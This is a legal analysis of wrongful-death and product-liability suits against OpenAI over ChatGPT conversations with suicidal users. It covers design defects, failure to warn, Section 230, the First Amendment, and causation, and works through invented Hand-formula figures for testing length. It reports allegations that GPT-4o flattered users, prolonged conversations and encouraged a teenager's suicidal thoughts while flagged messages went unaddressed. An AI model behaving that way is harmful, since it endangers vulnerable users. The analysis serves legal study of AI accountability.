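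The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that five features are defects: a memory that stores personal details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. Evidence that OpenAI rushed is directly relevant to whether it took reasonable care over these features. It would help the family to show that the schedule left no time to examine how memory and flattery work together, or that executives ignored a warning.

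Besides showing that testing was rushed, the family needs to connect the shorter schedule to a particular feature, and that feature to the death. OpenAI's best response is that people wanted these features for good reasons and that its staff considered the risks before launch.

### Strict liability for design

In strict liability, California courts use two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff can win under either.

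Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it turned out to be less safe than ordinary buyers would assume, provided the user handled it in a way that the maker intended or could have predicted. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited this test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. The families can argue that nobody expects a homework helper to encourage a child's suicidal thoughts, and that jurors can recognize this without expert testimony. OpenAI can reply that consumers have no settled expectations about how a language model behaves over months of conversation, so the case belongs under the other test.

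Under the risk-benefit test, the family must first prove that the design caused the death. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, as Chief Justice Guerrero explained in her concurrence in *Gilead*. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, and the feasibility, cost, and disadvantages of a safer design.

The obvious candidate for a safer design in the Raines' case is the older rule of outright refusal, which they accuse OpenAI of dropping. If they are right, OpenAI had already built and used this alternative. OpenAI can argue that outright refusal has its own dangers, because it turns away people who may have nobody else to talk to.

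Haste matters much less in a strict product liability claim because jurors judge the product, and even a careful company loses if its product meets the legal test for a defect. Emails about the launch date might still be admitted if they show that engineers had a workable fix. OpenAI will probably ask the judge to exclude the other emails as irrelevant and likely to inflame the jury. Losing them would do little harm to a family whose evidence about testing is weak, since it could win without learning how many weeks of testing OpenAI had planned.

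California exempts prescription drugs from strict liability for design defects, partly because the state's Supreme Court feared such liability would discourage research. AI companies could ask for a similar exemption, but the existing one does not cover them.

### Failure to warn

A warning claim concerns what the company told users. Under negligence, the plaintiff must prove that the company knew or had reason to know of the danger, had no reason to think users would recognize it, and did not take reasonable care to warn them. Under strict liability, the plaintiff need only show that the company did not adequately warn of a risk "known or knowable" from the best scientific knowledge available at the time, even if its decision not to warn was reasonable.

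The Raines plead both versions, but if a jury rejects the strict-liability version, they may lose the negligence version too. The first jury in *Valentine* rejected the strict-liability version, and Reardon held that this verdict also defeated the negligence version because the strict duty is broader.

Evidence of haste helps here only if it also shows what OpenAI knew, as a tester's objection about a specific danger would.

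Proving that a danger was "knowable" is harder if nobody ran the relevant test. Outside scientists had been publishing research on silicone for decades before Valentine's operation, but only OpenAI and the people it invited could examine GPT-4o before May 2024. If jurors consider only what outside scientists knew, a company gets more protection by keeping its product more secret. The families can use *Borel* to argue that a manufacturer should know what reasonable testing would have revealed. OpenAI can answer that *Valentine* rejected almost the same argument. It is hard to predict which side would win because outsiders were able to study the product in *Valentine*.

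The families may avoid the problem because the duty to warn continues after release. OpenAI wrote about emotional reliance in its August 2024 system card, a month before Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly. His parents could argue that the company should have warned users by then, regardless of what it knew in May. OpenAI might argue that the card was a disclosure, but few teenagers or parents would have read it.

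### Negligence in the release decision

The family could also challenge the release decision itself, which would make haste central to the claim. Under section 1714's general duty of care, they would argue that no careful company would have released this model on that date after so little testing.

The Raines did not plead ordinary negligence separately from their design and warning claims. Their law firm later did so for another plaintiff in the *Jane Doe v. OpenAI* Complaint (2026), which also alleges negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it.

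The California Supreme Court has since made such claims riskier. In *Gilead*, patients sued Gilead Sciences over kidney, bone and tooth injuries they blamed on TDF, an HIV drug. They conceded that TDF was not defective but alleged that Gilead had invented a safer drug, TAF, and stopped developing it in 2004 to protect its sales. Gilead said that TAF's early results had shown no clear advantage. It resumed the work in 2010, and TAF won federal approval in 2015.

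The Court of Appeal had allowed the negligence claim to continue. On August 3, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that decision six to one and ordered judgment for Gilead. Groban wrote that a drug manufacturer owes users of a nondefective drug no duty of care when it decides whether and when to bring an allegedly safer alternative to market.

He expressed "substantial doubt" that drug manufacturers owe a general duty of care in these decisions beyond the duty to sell products free from defects. But he left that question open, assumed that such a duty might exist, and made an exception to it using the factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). These include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, how blameworthy that conduct was, and the burden a duty would impose.

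On foreseeability, he noted that Gilead had compared TAF with TDF in only 30 people for two weeks, too small a trial to establish which drug was safer. The link to the patients' injuries was also remote, because TAF would have had to succeed in larger trials, win approval and be the drug each patient's doctor prescribed. Gilead had estimated that finishing the work would cost about $100 million. He also worried that companies might stop studying backup drugs if early results could later be used as evidence against them.

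Two of the separate opinions help OpenAI. Guerrero would have held that every negligence claim over a manufacturer's product requires a defect. Justice Kruger, joined by two colleagues, wrote that existing precedent ruled out the patients' theory and that the majority had only assumed otherwise for argument's sake. Four of the seven justices therefore rejected the theory, although one of the four was an appeals court judge sitting temporarily. Justice Evans dissented, arguing that drug companies should owe ordinary care like everyone else, and that recognizing a duty does not mean a company has breached it.

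OpenAI can argue from *Gilead* that launch dates and test budgets are the kind of development decisions that juries should not second-guess. But unlike the patients in *Gilead*, the families allege that the product was defective, and they object to the release of the model their relatives used, not to a delay in releasing another one. GPT-4o also reached its users without a regulator's approval or a doctor's prescription. Groban himself contrasted the patients' claim with ordinary cases about "a product that actually reached the market".

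Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) also notes that the court's reasoning depends heavily on how little testing the alternative drug had undergone. *Gilead* would be a much greater obstacle to a claim that OpenAI took too long to replace GPT-4o with a safer model. For the release claim, it mainly makes proving a defect very important, so a family that proves only a rushed schedule will probably lose.

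### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability, and the limits discussed in *Gilead*, apply to products, a word courts traditionally used for physical things. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court considered a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers became ill and needed liver transplants. It held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. OpenAI can make the same argument about text that ChatGPT produces.

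In her May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway took a narrower view, allowing product claims over defects in the Character.AI app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Under that approach, the Raines could sue over ChatGPT's memory feature more easily than over a particular sentence ChatGPT wrote. She ruled at an early stage of the case, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her order.

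Judges in cases against social media companies have disagreed about similar questions. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected product liability claims against several platforms but let a negligence claim continue. A month later, a federal judge in Oakland examined the platforms feature by feature and treated some features as products. Judge Schulman does not have to follow either ruling. According to National Law Review, the coordinated plaintiffs are applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology.

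OpenAI has to be careful about how hard it argues that ChatGPT is a service. If a court agrees, the strict-liability claims fail, but OpenAI also loses its best argument that the families must prove a product defect. They could then sue for ordinary negligence, as Judge Kuhl allowed the social media plaintiffs to do. If ChatGPT is a product, the families must prove a defect but not carelessness. They can plead both claims until a court decides whether ChatGPT is a product.

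### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. OpenAI raised it as a defense in the Raine case.

The families first reply that they are suing over what OpenAI did before release, when it cut the testing and chose the design. Some courts have accepted similar arguments. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents claimed that a Snapchat feature displaying a user's speed had encouraged a fatal car crash. A federal appeals court let them sue because their claim concerned the company's own design, not anything a user had posted. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively declined to dismiss under Section 230 the state's suit over TikTok's allegedly addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets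 Boost From Judge* (2026).

But the timing of the conduct is not always enough. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a man assaulted a girl after meeting her online, and her family sued over the site's missing safety measures. Another federal appeals court held that the claim was about publishing users' communications and dismissed it.

The families can reply more simply that ChatGPT generated the messages itself. The statute protects services from liability for other people's information, but not for information they helped create. OpenAI could argue that the model draws on other people's text and responds to what users type. That argument seems weak when the harmful words appear in no earlier document, though it would be stronger if ChatGPT had only repeated a passage from someone else's website.

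### The First Amendment

OpenAI can also argue that ChatGPT's answers are speech, and that damages for harmful speech would make companies censor lawful conversations. A California appeals court accepted a similar defense in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), where parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's music for their son's suicide. The court held that the First Amendment protected the songs because they were neither intended nor likely to cause an immediate suicide.

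The families will again point to conduct before release, since a requirement to test a model for longer doesn't favor any opinion or ban any statement. OpenAI can reply that the claim still penalizes speech, because longer testing would have mattered only if it had changed what ChatGPT told users. This objection is serious, especially for claims over the tone or opinions of particular answers. It applies less to claims over age checks or a memory feature, which jurors can assess without judging an idea.

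A song for the general public also differs from a reply to one person who has just disclosed a plan to die. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to listeners who reached a traveling disc jockey first, and two teenagers racing to win forced another driver off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defense.

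In *Garcia*, Conway wrote that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' right to receive information. OpenAI can therefore raise the First Amendment defense again after the parties exchange evidence.

### The claim against Sam Altman

California holds executives liable for wrongs that they personally commit, direct or authorize, but not for a company's wrongs merely because of their position. The Raines accuse Altman of having "personally directed the reckless strategy" of rushing the release, and *Jane Doe* also names him as a defendant.

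The leading case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). During a crime wave, a condominium board ordered a resident to disconnect the outdoor lights she had installed for safety, and someone attacked her that night. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors individually. A plaintiff must show that a director either authorized the wrongful conduct or negligently failed to act on a danger under their control that they knew or should have known about. The plaintiff must also show that an ordinarily prudent person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

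The case against Altman therefore depends on what he knew. If he read a warning about suicidal users and refused to allow time to investigate it, he would resemble the directors who knew about the crimes and ordered the lights off. If he heard only that staff were tired and wanted another week, a jury could find that he made an ordinary business decision. He can also cite the preparedness representative's view that one week was enough for that team's tests. However, the business judgment rule, which protects directors from suits by shareholders, does not protect them from suits by people they injure.

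Negligence is a better basis for this claim than strict liability, which applies to businesses that make and sell a product. An executive who approves a launch is not usually a seller in that sense, so the family cannot rely on a defect alone in its case against Altman. The testing evidence therefore matters more against him than against any other defendant.

Altman's role also affects whether OpenAI could owe punitive damages. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a corporation pays punitive damages for an employee's malice only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved, approved the conduct, or knowingly kept on an unfit employee. OpenAI could therefore owe punitive damages for his conduct even if the court dismissed him as a defendant.

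## Deciding whether a shortened test period was unreasonable

The hypothetical lab planned 12 weeks of testing but did only one week. Whether that was a breach depends on how long a reasonable lab would have tested, which could be anywhere between one and 12 weeks.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944, shortly after men from a tug readjusted its mooring lines, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody was aboard to notice the damage and call for help. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the loss.

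He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability (P) that the barge will break away, the loss (L) if it does, and the burden (B) of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that P rises in a storm or a crowded harbor, and that B is never zero because a bargee has to go ashore sometimes. He held that the company should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, because boats were constantly moving in the "haste and bustle" of wartime. Plaintiffs can cite that remark because Hand treated haste as a reason to expect mistakes and therefore to take more care.

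California courts don't have to follow a federal shipping case, but they weigh the same factors in a negligent-design claim. The judge asks jurors what a reasonably careful company would have done in the same situation, without showing them the formula. Lawyers can use the formula to organize their evidence on that question.

The formula works best when applied to one week of testing at a time. A lab should test for another week as long as the harm it can expect to prevent by doing so is greater than the cost of the delay. It is careless if it stops while that is still true, but not if it stops once that is no longer true, even if it later turns out to have missed something.

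### How long the hypothetical lab should have tested

Suppose the lab had made these estimates before its release decision:

- There is a 0.5 probability that the model has a particular danger, such as encouraging suicidal users late in long conversations.
- If the danger exists, t weeks of testing have a 1 − e^(−t/6) chance of finding it, so early weeks achieve more than later ones.
- The danger would do $120 million of harm across all users, and finding it before release would avert half of that.
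- Each week of delay costs $2.5 million.

Detection is therefore worth $30 million (0.5 × $120 million × 0.5), and t weeks of testing prevent an expected loss of $30 million × (1 − e^(−t/6)).

| Week of testing | Chance of having found the danger by then, if it exists | Expected harm that this week averts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | $4.6m |
| 2 | 28% | $3.9m |
| 3 | 39% | $3.3m |
| 4 | 49% | $2.8m |
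| 5 | 57% | $2.4m |
| 12 | 86% | $0.7m |

The fourth week of testing is worth more than the $2.5 million it costs, but the fifth is worth slightly less than its cost, so on these figures reasonable testing lasts four weeks. The lab was careless to stop after one week, but it would not have been careless to drop the last eight weeks of its plan.

This affects how the family should plead its case. If it names all 11 missing weeks as the untaken precaution, the lab can show that they would have cost $27.5 million in delay and prevented only about $21.3 million of harm. If it names just the next three, they would have cost $7.5 million and prevented about $10 million of harm. The family can therefore show breach by naming three weeks but not by naming 11. However, naming three makes causation harder to prove, since three extra weeks are less likely than 11 to have found the danger.

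### How the answer changes with the estimates

Changing one estimate at a time gives very different test periods:

| Change to the example | Reasonable test period |
|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks |
| The danger would do $240m of harm | 8 weeks |
| Finding it averts three quarters of the harm | 7 weeks |
| The danger has a 0.25 probability | None |
| Delay costs $1m a week | 10 weeks |
| Delay costs $5m a week | None |

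If the danger is half as likely, the first week averts only $2.3 million in expected harm and is no longer worth running. That result looks absurd, partly because the example counts only one danger, while a real week of testing would cover many. But it shows how widely the experts could disagree. With the other figures unchanged, one week is enough if the danger would do less than about $77 million of harm, and the full 12 weeks are justified only if it would do more than about $407 million.

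The family should therefore look for estimates the lab made at the time, such as revenue forecasts for a later launch. It should also remind jurors that L covers everyone the danger could have hurt. Much of the trial evidence will concern one death, but the lab was deciding whether to release the model to millions of people.

The example also assumes that the lab fixes its schedule in advance and pays for every week. A lab that can stop as soon as it finds the danger should be willing to test for longer, because it pays for the later weeks only if the earlier ones found nothing. After five weeks without a finding, the probability of the danger has fallen from 50 to about 30 percent, and a sixth week is still worth about $2.8 million. A seventh is worth just under $2.5 million, so this lab should be ready to test for six weeks. The families therefore have a reason to criticize a fixed launch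 date, regardless of how much testing it allowed.

Better tests can reduce expected harm more than extra time does. If the lab's tests found dangers twice as fast, four weeks of testing would have a 74 percent chance of finding the danger instead of 49 percent, and would avert another $7.5 million of expected harm.

The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* identifies a candidate for such a test. In OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but 73.5 percent in multi-turn tests. OpenAI can reply that it built the multi-turn test a year after the launch, using what it had learned in the meantime. It can also point out that the Raines later call the problem of long conversations a "distraction" in the same complaint and say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. If that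 is right, the missing multi-turn test matters less.

The Raines also name precautions that take no extra testing time, including age checks, parental controls and a hard stop when a user talks about suicide. Each has its own burden, and jurors could find that OpenAI should have taken one of them even if they accept its test schedule.

### Industry custom

Companies accused of carelessness often answer that they did what everyone else in the business did. In the leading case on that defense, two tugs towing coal barges to New York in March 1928 passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather, then ran into a gale that sank two of the barges. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds, but neither tug had a working radio. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios.

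Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts have the final say. The industry in this case had no settled practice, and when some companies thought a device necessary and others did not, he was willing to say that the careful ones were right.

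No lab's full test schedules are public, so neither side can yet prove how long testing customarily lasts. If OpenAI shows that its rivals also tested their models for a week or two, jurors may be reluctant to single it out, though they would be free to find that the whole industry tested too little. The families need to identify only one competitor that ran long-conversation tests on self-harm by the spring of 2024. But Hand also stressed that a radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that the tugs had no other way to get the forecast. The families would have to show something similar about the missing test.

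*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, provides some evidence of custom. Its findings say that major developers had already made published safety frameworks "an industry best practice". This helps a family suing a lab that had no framework, but it does not help prove how long a lab should test for suicide risk, because SB 53 defines these frameworks as rules for managing catastrophic risks.

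### The lab's own rules, staff warnings and motive

A lab's test plan shows how much testing its own specialists thought necessary before the lab came under pressure to launch. California courts generally let jurors consider a company's failure to follow its own safety rules as evidence of carelessness, but those rules do not set the legal standard. If they did, a company that planned more testing than the law required would be worse off than one that planned almost none, and its lawyers would advise it to write shorter plans. The hypothetical lab cut 11 weeks from its testing schedule, but reasonable care required only three of them.

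Jurors can learn more from how a lab departed from its plan than from how much testing time it cut. They will think better of executives who recorded their reasons, kept the most relevant tests and arranged a fallback. OpenAI's preparedness team says it had a fallback. If nobody at OpenAI arranged a similar one for the self-harm tests, the comparison would hurt the company.

A published promise to test could also support a separate claim for negligent undertaking, which requires someone who takes on a protective task to perform it with care. Tech Justice Law's complaint for Michael Lines includes this claim. The plaintiff would usually have to show that the poor performance increased the danger or that someone relied on the promise. Few users read a lab's safety framework before they open a chatbot, so increased danger is probably easier to prove.

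Staff warnings matter because they change P, the probability of the danger. If a tester in the hypothetical lab reports a troubling conversation and P rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the reasonable test period grows from four weeks to seven. A general complaint about long hours would barely change that period.

A lab can want to beat Google without being careless, since companies race each other all the time. The motive matters mainly because it helps to show what delay would have cost. Suppose $1.5 million of the hypothetical lab's $2.5 million weekly loss is business that would go to a rival for a few weeks. The family can argue that this money only moves between companies, so the cost to society is $1 million a week. On that view, reasonable testing lasts ten weeks instead of four. The lab will answer that its own losses are a real burden and that no court expects a company to ignore them. *Carroll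 Towing* does not settle the point, because Hand never explained whose costs count.

Some scholars would have courts examine the AI system rather than the length of its testing. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose treating a system's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care when deciding which people or companies are at fault. This approach would help a lab that tested briefly but built strong safeguards. It would also help the Raines, whose allegations about missing hard stops are better documented than their allegations about the test schedule.

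### Statutes and negligence per se

Some of the families allege negligence per se. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a company that broke a safety law is presumed careless only if the violation caused the death, the law was meant to prevent that kind of event, and the victim belonged to a group the law was meant to protect. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.

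California, New York and Illinois have all passed relevant AI safety laws since 2025. None was in force when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so that release cannot be negligence per se under any of them. The laws do matter for later models and conversations.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which would help a plaintiff date any cut in promised testing. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty for breaking the framework, which is up to $1 million per violation. But the law preserves other remedies, so a family could still try to rely on a violation in a negligence suit.

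California's SB 53 is hard to apply to a user's suicide because it defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. One suicide after months of conversation does not meet this definition, and neither would 60 separate suicides. SB 53 also sets no minimum test period. A family may get the most use from the legislators' statement that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", which suggests that they expected ordinary negligence law to keep applying.

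California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, fits these deaths much better. It bars a company from offering a companion chatbot without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. The company must also remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages and attorney's fees, so a family might not need to rely on negligence per se.

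The definition of a companion depends on what a system can do. It covers one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which weakens any argument by OpenAI that ChatGPT is a general assistant and not a companion. The exemption for productivity tools covers only bots used solely for such purposes. For a testing claim, it is harder to decide whether a company "maintains" a protocol if it has one on paper but never checked that it works in a long conversation. Families will say that an untested protocol prevents nothing, while OpenAI will say that legislators required a protocol and chose not to require a particular test of it.

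SB 243 may also not cover Mathias Habib's case. He died in April 2026, after the law took effect, but he died in Lebanon. The law applies to companies that make a chatbot available to users in California, as OpenAI does, but its text is unclear on whether those companies owe the same duties to users elsewhere.

The Lines complaint contains a count headed "Negligence (Cal. Business Code)". The heading does not cite a section, and California's Business and Professions Code includes many laws besides SB 53 and SB 243.

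New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its findings repeat SB 53's phrase about "taking due care" almost word for word. Only New York's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*. A family could cite the act as evidence of what legislators expect, but a missed report to the state would be a weak basis for a negligence per se claim over a suicide.

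Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois courts generally treat a breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, not as negligence per se. The audits may matter more in practice, because they would give plaintiffs an outside account of how a lab was managing its risks at a given date.

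### The labs' best case

OpenAI's most important argument is that some dangers appear only once the public is using a model. No group of testers can reproduce millions of people talking to a model for months, so a lab has to release it, watch what happens and correct it. Altman defended this approach at a conference in April 2025 as a way to get feedback "while the stakes are relatively low."

The Hand formula supports this argument. Suppose that public use would reveal the hypothetical danger early enough for the lab to prevent three quarters of the harm. Testing before release could reduce only the remaining $30 million, and even the first week of testing would be worth just $1.2 million. A lab that could learn so quickly from public use could reasonably do very little testing for this danger before release.

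It would have to learn that quickly, though. On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued and more than 15 months after it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 percent confidence, and that no safeguard intervened. If they can prove this, it badly damages the defense, because a lab cannot justify light testing by promising to learn from its users and then fail to act on what its own systems detect. Even a lab that acted promptly would have to explain why it did not release the model to a smaller group of adults first.

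Labs also argue that delay harms the people who would have benefited from the model. In September 2025, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people who die by suicide each week had probably talked about it with ChatGPT. A better model might persuade some of them to get help, in which case a month of extra testing could lead to more deaths. To apply the Hand formula properly, a jury must count this possible harm as well as the harms of release. But the argument assumes that the new model is safer for those people than the old one, which is what the testing was supposed to establish. Users would also have had earlier versions of ChatGPT during a delay, so they would have missed only the improvement.

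OpenAI can point out that no law or professional body sets a standard length for safety tests, and that it could not have known how many weeks a jury would later demand. The company in *Carroll Towing* was in the same position. Hand wrote that no general rule could fix how long a bargee may be away, but he still held that the company should have had someone aboard that afternoon. The lack of a standard should still make jurors cautious in close cases. A lab that tested for three weeks when an expert recommends four has a much better case than one that tested for only one.

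The families will find it hardest to answer the argument that hindsight misleads jurors. Before release, the hypothetical lab put the probability of the danger at 0.5. After a death, jurors may reason as if the lab had known the danger existed. Raising the probability to 1 doubles the value of detection to $60 million and extends the reasonable test period from four weeks to eight. Jurors could therefore find a lab careless for testing for only six weeks, even though that was reasonable given what it knew before release.

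Evidence from before the release is the best protection against hindsight bias. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand relied on the captains of other tows who had judged the danger and taken shelter that afternoon, before anyone knew how bad the storm would be. He gave less weight to one defendant captain's admission that he would have turned back, because the question had described the forecast as a "storm warning". A lawyer questioning OpenAI's staff should likewise show them the test result in the form they would have seen in May 2024, without calling it a suicide warning.

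Section 1151 of the Evidence Code also limits hindsight by barring plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence. OpenAI will invoke it against evidence of its parental controls, and perhaps of its multi-turn tests for GPT-5. The Raines can answer that GPT-4o's score on those tests is information about the model, not an improvement to it. The rule does not apply to strict liability claims, so jurors may still hear the evidence, with an instruction to ignore it when they decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

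None of these arguments works for the hypothetical lab on its original figures, because one week of testing is well short of four even when judged without hindsight. A lab that stopped after three weeks would have a good chance of defending its decision with them.

### When haste becomes conscious disregard

For punitive damages, section 3294 of California's Civil Code defines malice to include despicable conduct done with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a drunk-driving case, the California Supreme Court explained that the defendant must have known the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them.

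The Raines allege that Altman brought GPT-4o to market "with knowledge of insufficient safety testing." That may not be enough, because an executive can know that a test period was short without knowing that the product will probably hurt someone. The family's case becomes much stronger if a tester told Altman that the model encouraged suicidal users and he released it unchanged to meet the launch date. An executive who hears of a possible danger and refuses to let anyone investigate falls between those two cases. Jurors could treat that refusal as a deliberate choice not to know, but they would need clear and convincing evidence that he understood what he was avoiding.

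Compressed testing can therefore work against the family here, because a lab that tests less knows less, and its executives can more easily say that nobody told them. The Raines try to address this by alleging that OpenAI either found the model's weakness in long conversations during its shortened tests and released it anyway, or learned of the weakness in the following months. Only the first would make the release decision malicious, but the second would support punitive damages for leaving GPT-4o available without a fix.

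The second version may be easier to prove. The Raines allege, on information and belief, that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises after the launch. They also say that in February 2025, two months before Adam died, the company took self-harm off its list of prohibited content and told the model only to take extra care. If executives made that change after seeing the data, the family would have evidence that they acted knowingly and deliberately. The 377 flagged messages are weaker evidence on this point, because an automatic flag does not show that any officer or managing agent knew about Adam.

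A lab's own cost calculations can also become evidence of malice. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. The evidence showed that managers knew from crash tests the tank was dangerous and put off inexpensive fixes to save money. A lab that compares the cost of delay with the harm it expects is doing what the Hand formula requires, and a record of that comparison can help prove that it took care. The same record would be very damaging if it showed that executives knew of a probable danger to users, could have fixed it cheaply, and launched anyway because a rival was about to launch.

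## Deciding whether longer testing would have prevented the death

Even if a jury agrees that the hypothetical lab was careless to test its model for one week instead of four, the family must still prove cause in fact. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects causation to decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims against OpenAI.

In a testing claim, jurors must decide whether the person would still have died if the lab had tested for longer. They may want to ask instead whether the person would have died if the chatbot had never existed. That is the wrong comparison, because a lab that tested for longer would still have released a model, possibly the same one with the same fault.

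The same problem arose over a drug in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). In February 1989, a naval hospital in Connecticut mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take 1,600 milligrams a day of Danocrine, twice the maximum dose. Her doctor had prescribed the drug for infertility. She took that dose for a month, then developed primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare disease of the arteries in the lungs, and died in 1991. Her husband had to prove that Danocrine caused the disease, but Judge Calabresi explained that this was "only half the story". Because the hospital's carelessness was the excessive dose, the husband also had to prove that the excess, and not just the drug, caused her illness.

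The families suing OpenAI must also prove, as a second step, that longer testing would have prevented the death. Proof that GPT-4o contributed to the death does not establish this. Strict liability does not require this step, because jurors compare the product with a safer version and need not ask how the company would have come to build it.

### The four links

Longer testing would have saved the person only if four things had all happened:

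1. The extra testing finds the danger.
2. The lab acts on the finding, by fixing the model or holding it back.
3. The fix lasts until the date of the death, through later updates and in conversations like this person's.
4. The person survives because the model behaves differently.

Each probability assumes that the earlier links have held, so multiplying them gives the chance that longer testing would have prevented the death.

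Jurors can use hindsight when they decide causation, although they must avoid it when they decide breach. Before release, the hypothetical lab put the probability of the danger at 0.5. Assume that the lab's single week of testing missed the danger and that the family has since proved it existed. Under the detection formula used for breach, n more weeks of testing would have found it with probability 1 − e^(−n/6). That probability is 0.84 for the 11 weeks the lab cut from its plan, but only 0.39 for the three more weeks that reasonable care required.

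Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the lab would have acted, a 0.9 chance that the fix would have lasted, and a 0.7 chance that the person would have survived. These figures, like the others, are invented.

| Further testing | Finds the danger | All four links | All four, if the law presumes that the lab acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks, which care required | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 weeks, for a lab free to stop once it finds the danger | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
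| 11 weeks, the rest of the plan | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

Without the presumption, the family loses in every row, even the last, where each link taken alone is more likely than not. Jurors do not have to multiply the probabilities of the separate elements of negligence, but all four links belong to one element, causation, so the family must show that the four together are more likely than not. The family's lawyer will want jurors to consider the links one at a time and agree to each. The lab's lawyer should ask them how likely it is that all four would have held.

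A longer testing period hardly helps the family. The probabilities of the last three links multiply to 0.504, so the overall probability exceeds one half only if the testing would have been more than 99 percent likely to find the danger, which on this formula takes another 29 weeks. If the family relies on the three weeks, no evidence about the later links can raise the overall probability above one half, because the first link is already below that.

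A better test could help the family's case more than a longer one. Suppose the lab should have run a set of long conversations with simulated suicidal users, and that this test had a 0.95 chance of exposing the fault. The probability that testing would have prevented the death is then 0.48, or 0.60 if the law presumes that the lab would have acted on the result. The family should therefore name a specific test the lab didn't run as the untaken precaution whenever the records allow, and use the weeks cut from the schedule to explain why nobody ran it.

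### Choosing between three weeks and eleven

The lab will argue that only the three missing weeks matter, because four weeks of testing in total would have met its duty. If four weeks would still have missed the danger, the person would have died even without a breach. Making the lab pay for what the twelfth week might have found would turn its plan to test longer than the law required into a legal duty.

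The family can answer that cause in fact concerns what would really have happened. No one at the lab proposed a four-week test, and without the early launch date, staff would have followed the plan and run all 12 weeks. This is a reasonable description of the facts, but it removes the lab's wish to launch early, when the counterfactual should remove only the breach, which was testing for less than four weeks.

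The family's best authority is a case over the deaths of Morris Haft and his five-year-old son Mark, who drowned in the pool of the Lone Palm Hotel, a Palm Springs motel, in June 1961. State law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign saying there was none, and it did neither. The owners argued that the missing sign was their only relevant failure, and that a sign would have changed nothing because the Hafts could see the pool had no lifeguard.

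In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), Justice Tobriner rejected this argument for a unanimous California Supreme Court. The court held that an owner who had ignored both options could not limit its liability to the consequences of ignoring the cheaper one, and it compared what happened with what a lifeguard would have done.

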